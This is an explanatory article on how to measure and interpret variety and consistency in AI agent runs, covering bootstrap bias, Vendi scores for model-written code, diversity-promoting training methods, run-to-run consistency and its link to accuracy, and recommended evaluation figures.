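Testers often estimate uncertainty with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws runs from the original set, with replacement, to make many new samples of the same size. Resampling makes diversity look too low, because each sample usually repeats some runs and leaves out others. Agent A used the dresser in one of its six successes, and about a third of bootstrap samples leave out that run. The samples contain 2.56 strategies on average, although A used three.

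*One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) avoids this kind of bootstrap when measuring the variety of 73 website designs. The designs have an order-2 Vendi score of 12.0, and leaving out one site at a time gives a 95% interval of 9.1 to 15.0. Repeatedly drawing 66 of the 73 sites without replacement gives a much narrower range of 11.0 to 12.8, but any two of those samples share most of their sites, so the first interval is safer to report.

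If there are many tasks, the tester can calculate the score for each task and then bootstrap the tasks, as Fu, Lin and colleagues did. This leaves the runs within each task intact. Ko and colleagues, by contrast, measured diversity in WebShop on only three shopping sessions, with 20 runs of each. Their own method had an ESD of 0.22, compared with 0.12 for a standard method, but three sessions are weak evidence about shopping tasks in general.

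### How varied are programs written by models?

For DivAlgo, Jangra and Muresan compared programs written by 24 models with programs written by people. Each model wrote 50 programs for each of 1,000 competition problems, and the researchers calculated Vendi scores for the programs that passed the tests. The models wrote each program in a single reply, so they couldn't run and revise their code as an agent would.

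The average score was 14.27 for people and 4.84 for the highest-scoring model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini's score is 34% of the human score, but the paper reports about 31%. It doesn't explain the calculation, but the figure matches a comparison of equal numbers of programs. Gemini had about 43 correct programs per problem and people had about 27, which favored Gemini. When Jangra and Muresan drew equal numbers for each problem, Gemini scored 4.18 and people scored 13.29, a ratio of 31%.

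This correction makes the comparison between one model and people fair, but the resulting percentages still can't rank the models.

| Model | Programs compared per problem | Model's score | People's score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24.7 | 4.18 | 13.29 | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.9 | 4.32 | 11.29 | 38% |
| Phi-4 | 18.5 | 3.22 | 8.79 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7.8 | 3.04 | 3.59 | 85% |

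Qwen2.5 0.5B, the weakest of the 24 models, has by far the highest ratio. Fewer than 1% of its programs were correct, and it solved only 49 problems more than once. With about eight programs to compare on each of those problems, people could not show much more variety than the model. To rank the models, a tester would have to use the same problems and number of programs for each.

The percentage also depends on the choice of score. By average pairwise distance, Gemini 3.8 Flash's programs were 47% as diverse as people's when the distance was computed with an embedding model, and 21% when it was computed from the programs' structure. People's programs were more varied by all of these measures, but no single percentage is definitive.

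The embedding model behind the Vendi scores is only moderately accurate. It was tested on pairs of programs that a panel of six language models had labeled similar or different, and it rated a similar pair as more alike than a different pair about 73% of the time. The human programs may also be unusually varied. Jangra and Muresan narrowed down an original collection of about 176 correct programs per problem with a method that favors programs far apart. If the 27 or so in the comparison came from that step, a random group of programmers would probably score lower than 14.27.

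### Asking for variety

Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.2 increased the Vendi score of Gemma 4 31B, an open model, from 3.8 to 5.3, with almost no change in accuracy. For the weaker Phi-4, the score rose from 1.9 to 3.9, but the share of correct programs fell from 33.5% to 27.6%.

Asking for variety usually worked better. In one method, the model wrote five different programs in a single reply. In the other, it wrote up to five programs one at a time, and each time it saw its earlier programs and had to use a fundamentally different approach. The table shows Vendi scores for all correct programs.

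| Model | Ordinary prompt | Five programs in one reply | Shown its earlier programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.8 | 8.9 | 11.0 |

Unequal numbers of successes distort this comparison too. Gemma 4 E4B had 18 correct programs per problem with the first method and about 31 with the second. Its Vendi score was higher with the second method, but its average pairwise distance was higher with the first (0.275 against 0.252).

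Jangra and Muresan also drew 25 correct programs from Gemma 4 31B and 25 from people on each of 412 problems where both had enough. With the second method, the model reached 70.5% of the human score. This is the study's best evidence that models can produce many approaches they rarely use unless asked. Combining ordinary programs from all 24 models gave a score of 6.7, lower than the 8.8 for Gemma 4 31B alone when it saw its earlier programs. Both scores are adjusted for the number of human programs.

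Prompting was less successful at reproducing particular human solutions. For some problems, the researchers had two human programs with different general approaches, and they checked whether ten programs from Gemma 4 31B covered both. They did on 28% of the problems with an ordinary prompt and on 61% when the model saw its earlier programs. Ten other human programs covered both on 70%. When the two human programs differed only in their data structures, the model covered both on 10% of the problems with an ordinary prompt and on 23% when it saw its earlier programs, compared with 80% for the other human programs.

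When the researchers named an approach that a model didn't normally use and asked for it, the share of the model's programs that used that approach rose from 15% to only 35%.

A tester can use the same prompts with agents but should report the results separately from ordinary runs, because an agent may produce far more strategies on request than it uses by default.

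## Telling useful variety from unreliability

Agent A put the spray bottle in the cabinet in six of eight runs, using three routes. This variety seems useful if a bottle might go missing, but it may suggest unreliability to someone who needs the chore done every time. Studies from 2026 support both interpretations.

### Training agents to vary their strategies

Fu and colleagues trained several agents from the same 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld's household chores. In ordinary group-based reinforcement learning, the agent does eight runs of a chore and learns from how each run compares with the group's average. Giving all eight the same bonus for variety would have no effect, because it would raise the average by the same amount. Their method, Trajectory-guided Joint Policy Optization (TJPO), gives each run its own bonus, which grows with its distance from the other seven.

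When the distance depended on which locations the agent visited, location diversity among successful runs rose from 0.0858 to 0.1316. The success rate fell from 91.6% to 90.5%, a difference of 11 successes in 1,024 runs, which could easily be chance. The success rate fell further with other kinds of variety, to 86.8% when the agent earned the bonus for varying its types of action. This may be partly because the bonus also rewards unusual runs that fail.

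To find out whether varied routes are useful, Fu and colleagues chose 15 chores in which the agent could get the object from either of two kinds of place, and put each kind off limits in turn. In one test, the instructions told the agent to avoid the off-limits places, and a run succeeded only if the agent obeyed. In another, the places were unavailable without warning, so the agent's first attempt to use one failed and used up a step. Each agent did 240 runs in each test. The researchers used a TJPO agent trained with a larger bonus.

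| Condition | Ordinary training | TJPO |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Instructions forbid one kind of place | 77.1% | 85.4% |
| One kind of place is unavailable | 77.9% | 85.4% |

The gains are 8.3 and 7.5 points. Each would have a margin of error of about 7 points even if all 240 runs were independent, and the runs cover only 15 chores and one trained agent per method. The result is encouraging, but a repeat with more chores could change it.

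The design rules out the explanation that the TJPO agent avoided the blocked places by luck. An agent that picks between two places at random will miss the blocked one half the time, and so will an agent that always goes to the same place, because the researchers blocked each kind in turn. If both agents headed straight for one of the two, they met the obstacle equally often, and the difference came from what they did next. On that assumption, the ordinary agent recovered from about 57% of its encounters with a blocked place and the TJPO agent from about 73%.

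The ordinary agent's routes varied less, yet it still succeeded in more than three-quarters of the disrupted runs. An agent with a low diversity score may therefore still have other strategies to use when its usual one fails.

Ko and colleagues encouraged variety at individual decisions with Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO). DDO returns to an intermediate point in a successful run, has a large model try other actions there, and continues the run from each one to see whether it succeeds. It then trains a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to favor the actions that led to success and to spread its choices more evenly among them. For example, if the small model was originally nine times as likely to choose one successful action as another, the training target reduces that ratio to three.

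The table compares DDO with its starting model, which had already been trained on successful runs, and with DPO, a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse choices. Each cell gives the success rate, then the effective strategy diversity (ESD), the number of successful strategies per run.

| Benchmark | Starting model | DPO | DDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 82%, 0.49 | 84%, 0.43 | 92%, 0.52 |
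| BabaIsAI | 90%, 0.43 | 94%, 0.38 | 99%, 0.47 |
| WebShop | 26%, 0.17 | 26%, 0.12 | 36%, 0.22 |
| Average | 66%, 0.36 | 68%, 0.31 | 76%, 0.40 |

DPO reduced ESD on all three benchmarks, while DDO raised both ESD and the success rate. But ESD tends to rise with the success rate. Dividing average ESD by the average success rate gives about 0.55 for the starting model, 0.46 for DPO and 0.53 for DDO. These ratios are rough because ESD and the success rate come from different sets of runs, but they suggest that DDO mostly kept variety that DPO lost.

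Simpler ways of adding variety gave worse results than DDO. Increasing the DPO model's temperature to 1.5 raised its ESD almost to DDO's, but its success rate was 9 points lower. Ko and colleagues also trained a model only on the successful actions. On BabyAI and BabaIsAI, it reached at best an ESD of 0.47 and a success rate of 72%, compared with 0.50 and 96% for DDO. Without failed actions in its training data, a model apparently learns less well to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

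Ko and colleagues also tested recovery, but only on BabyAI. They took successful runs, replaced one action partway through with a different legal action, and let the same model continue. The DDO model succeeded in 75.2% of these runs, compared with 69.7% for DPO and 70.1% for another method designed to increase diversity. With at most 120 runs per method, the margin of error on the gap between DDO and DPO is about 11 points, twice the gap itself. The test also doesn't require a second strategy. If a left turn replaces a step forward, the agent can turn back and carry on as before. The results are therefore much weaker evidence for fallback strategies than those from the ALFWorld test with blocked places.

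### Inconsistent runs as a warning

Mehta ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions, 8,000 runs in all, and counted the different sequences of actions each model used per question. The models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 sequences. They were much more accurate on questions where they used one or two sequences than on those where they used four or more.

| Model | Sequences in ten runs | Accuracy with 1 or 2 sequences | Accuracy with 4 or more | Gap on easy questions |
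|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% | −0.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 6.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% | 16.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% | 11.2 points |

Hard questions would produce this pattern even if variation did no harm, because an agent that can't find a fact will try different searches in different runs and often end up with a wrong answer. Mehta therefore compared questions of similar difficulty, measured by the four models' average accuracy. On the 132 easiest questions, the gap shrank for every model and disappeared for Claude. On the 36 hardest, when answers were graded with the usual containment rule, three of the four models did slightly better when they were inconsistent, but with token F1 all four did better when they were consistent.

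After Mehta controlled for difficulty across all the questions, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and about zero for Claude. A correlation of −0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in accuracy. Difficulty therefore probably explains most of the original gap for every model except Gemini. The control may overcorrect slightly, because each model's own accuracy makes up a quarter of the difficulty measure.

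A small temperature test suggests that variation doesn't itself cause the errors. On 20 questions with five runs each, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the number of sequences for all four models (from 1.0 to 2.2 for Gemini, for example), but no model's accuracy changed by more than 2 points.

Disagreement between runs is still a useful warning. When Claude, GPT-5 and Llama answered only if three runs agreed, their accuracy rose from 74–82% to 87–88%, though they left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. Gemini gained only about a point. It often gave the same wrong answer every time, and checking for agreement can't reveal that. In all four models, 5.5–10% of questions had one or two sequences and a wrong majority answer. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), which describes a way to train agents to be more consistent, also acknowledges that its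 measure can't distinguish consistent failure from consistent success.

Inconsistency also makes it harder for testers to rank models. Mehta found that single runs ranked the models wrongly 29.3% of the time, judged against the ten-run averages. Much of this must come from two close pairs, since Claude led GPT-5 by 1.9 points and Llama led Gemini by 1.5. With only 200 questions, the ten-run ranking of those pairs isn't certain either.

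### Where the runs differ

Some differences between runs are more closely linked to failure than others. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. When a model called nearly the same tools in the same order each time, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when the sequence varied more. Variation in the details of the calls, such as the wording of a search, had no clear relationship with success. The grading partly explains the link between tool sequence and success, because a run failed if it left out a required tool, and leaving out a tool also changes the sequence.

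Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, merged ten runs of a task into a map of the situations the agent reached, and measured how often two runs chose the same action in the same situation. In one ALFWorld chore, the agent had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet, and all ten runs succeeded. The agent varied its search, where several choices are reasonable, but was completely consistent in the part that had to be right. At the start, five runs looked around and five went straight to the first countertop, so 20 of the 45 pairs of runs agreed (0.44). Agreement rose to 0.80 at that countertop, and once the runs reached the second countertop, they all took the same actions.

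Across tasks, Ma and colleagues' overall consistency score correlated strongly with success on ALFWorld (0.80 to 0.83, depending on the model) but weakly on WebShop (0.25 to 0.40), where agents sometimes made the same failed purchase repeatedly. The ALFWorld correlation may partly reflect run length. A situation that only one run reaches counts as zero agreement, and failed runs there were two to three times as long as successful ones, so they had more chances to reach new situations. Ma and colleagues also tried Mehta's method of counting different sequences, but on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, it predicted success no better than chance.

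### Outcome and trajectory consistency

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency of results separately from consistency of behavior. Their *outcome consistency* score, described earlier, averages $(2\hat p - 1)^2$ over tasks, where $\hat p$ is the success rate on each task. On the spray-bottle chore, agent A has $\hat p = 0.75$ and scores $(1.5-1)^2 = 0.25$, while agent B scores 1.

The score depends on the number of runs. For an agent with a true success rate of $p$, using $K$ runs adds $4p(1-p)/K$ to the score on average. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but with five runs it will average 0.2. Testers should therefore compare scores only when they come from the same number of runs.

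*Trajectory consistency* measures how similar the agent's actions are between $K$ runs at each of $T$ tasks:

$$C_{\text{traj}} = 1 - \frac{2}{TK(K-1)}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i<j} d_t^{(i,j)}.$$

$d_t^{(i,j)}$ is the distance between runs $i$ and $j$ on task $t$, and the formula subtracts the average distance from 1. Rabanser and colleagues use two distances. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often each type of action occurs and ignores the order. The other is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into the other's, divided by the length of the longer sequence.

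Agent A's three direct successes take five actions each, and the other three take six because the agent goes to the countertop first. If the tester records only the type of each action, turning a short run into a long one takes one insertion, a distance of 1/6. Nine of the 15 pairs of successes differ by this much, so the average distance is 0.10 and the consistency is 0.90. If the tester also records where the agent goes, consistency falls to 0.84. If the tester records only action types but uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, consistency is above 0.99. An agent can therefore use several routes and still score high for consistency, depending on what the tester records.

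Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models with five runs per task. The agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to solve a task. If so, some inconsistency results from greater ability.

By default, their overall consistency score weights outcomes, trajectories and resource use (such as time and money) equally, so an agent loses points for succeeding by a new route. They accept that an agent with several routes may cope better with obstacles, and suggest leaving trajectory consistency out of the score when that flexibility is valuable. Their position is therefore closer to Fu and colleagues' than the two sets of formulas suggest.

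### Variety that ignores the task

An agent can also vary its behavior in ways that have nothing to do with the task. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied this in the reasoning that agents write before they act. If $X$ is everything the agent has seen so far and $Z$ is its reasoning, the total entropy of the reasoning splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

*Mutual information*, $I(X;Z)$, measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. $H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning varies when the input stays the same.

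Suppose two agents face four equally common tasks. The first has two lines of reasoning specific to each task and picks between them at random with equal probability. The second picks in the same way from eight stock lines, whatever the task. Both agents have a total entropy of 3 bits. For the first agent, 2 of those bits depend on the task and 1 is variation within a task. For the second, all 3 are variation within a task. A tester who measured variety one task at a time would therefore rank the second agent higher.

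Wang and colleagues call this failure *template collapse*. To detect it, they take a piece of reasoning and calculate how likely the model was to write it for each task in a batch. If it is no more likely for its own task than for the others, the reasoning doesn't depend on the task. They trained small models with many different settings and found that the best measure of this dependence had a correlation of 0.39 with success rate, while measures of entropy had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. When training went wrong, dependence on the task also fell before the success rate did.

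The correlation of 0.39 is moderate, and it was the highest among several versions of the measure. The slightly negative figures for entropy show only that variety is a weak predictor of performance, not that it is harmful. The study also covers written reasoning, which can be generic even when the actions suit the task.

A tester could apply the same idea to actions by checking whether someone who sees only where an agent searched can guess what it was looking for. An agent that wanders at random would take varied routes but fail this check. Comparing runs of a single task wouldn't reveal the problem. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found, in six systems doing software tasks, that consistency within a task can differ from consistency across tasks.

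### Whether the findings conflict

Fu and colleagues and Ko and colleagues counted variety only among successful runs, while Mehta counted every run. These can be very different quantities. If $s$ is the success rate and the tester counts successful and failed runs as separate strategies, the entropy of all the runs is

$$H_{\text{all}} = h(s) + s\,H_{\text{success}} + (1-s)\,H_{\text{failure}},$$

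where $h(s) = -s\log_2 s - (1-s)\log_2(1-s)$ is the uncertainty about whether a run succeeds. Suppose agent A's two failures followed two further routes. Its total is then 2.16 bits, of which 0.81 comes from not knowing whether it will succeed, 1.09 from variety among its successes and 0.25 from variety among its failures. Only about half of A's variation is the kind that the training experiments tried to increase. A user would want to eliminate most of the rest.

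The studies also compared different things. Mehta compared questions for the same agent and found that an agent tends to vary more on questions it gets wrong. Fu and colleagues compared agents on the same chores and found that one agent could use more routes than another with little or no loss of success. Both patterns can occur in the same agent. For example, it might reach a spray bottle by several good routes but search aimlessly for an object it can't find.

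Measurement cannot settle the remaining disagreement, which is about what users need. For example, an auditor who has to approve each procedure will prefer an agent that always follows the same one, even if a more varied agent succeeds equally often.

Counting strategies in ordinary runs also can't show whether an agent has alternatives or merely switches at random. A blocking test can, if the tester does three things:

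1. Block each known source of the object in turn, as Fu and colleagues did, so that choosing at random gives no advantage.
2. Record which runs actually met the obstacle, and report how many of those succeeded.
3. Report separately the runs that never met it, since they say nothing about recovery.

For the spray-bottle chore, the tester would block the toilet in some runs and the dresser in others.

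### Which figures to report

The best figures depend on how people will use the agent.

| Use | Main figures | Additional figures |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts without supervision, for example on refunds | Success rate and pass^k | Outcome consistency |
| Someone checks several results and keeps a good one | Pass@k | Cost of the extra runs |
| Objects, tools or rules may change | Success with the usual route blocked | Recovery rate in runs that met the obstacle |
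| An auditor has to review the procedure | Success rate and trajectory consistency among successes | Forbidden actions in any run |
| People want a range of solutions to choose from | Number of strategies in equal numbers of successes | Whether the strategies suit the task |
| The agent should ask for help when unsure | Accuracy when several runs agree, and how often they agree | Share of tasks with the same wrong answer every time |

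Testers should choose the main measure before they see the results, because which agent looks better can depend on the measure. On the spray-bottle chore, agent B scores higher on success rate, pass^k and both kinds of consistency, while agent A uses more strategies. Neither agent has a result yet for the blocked route, which is the measure that matters most to someone whose spray bottles are often moved.
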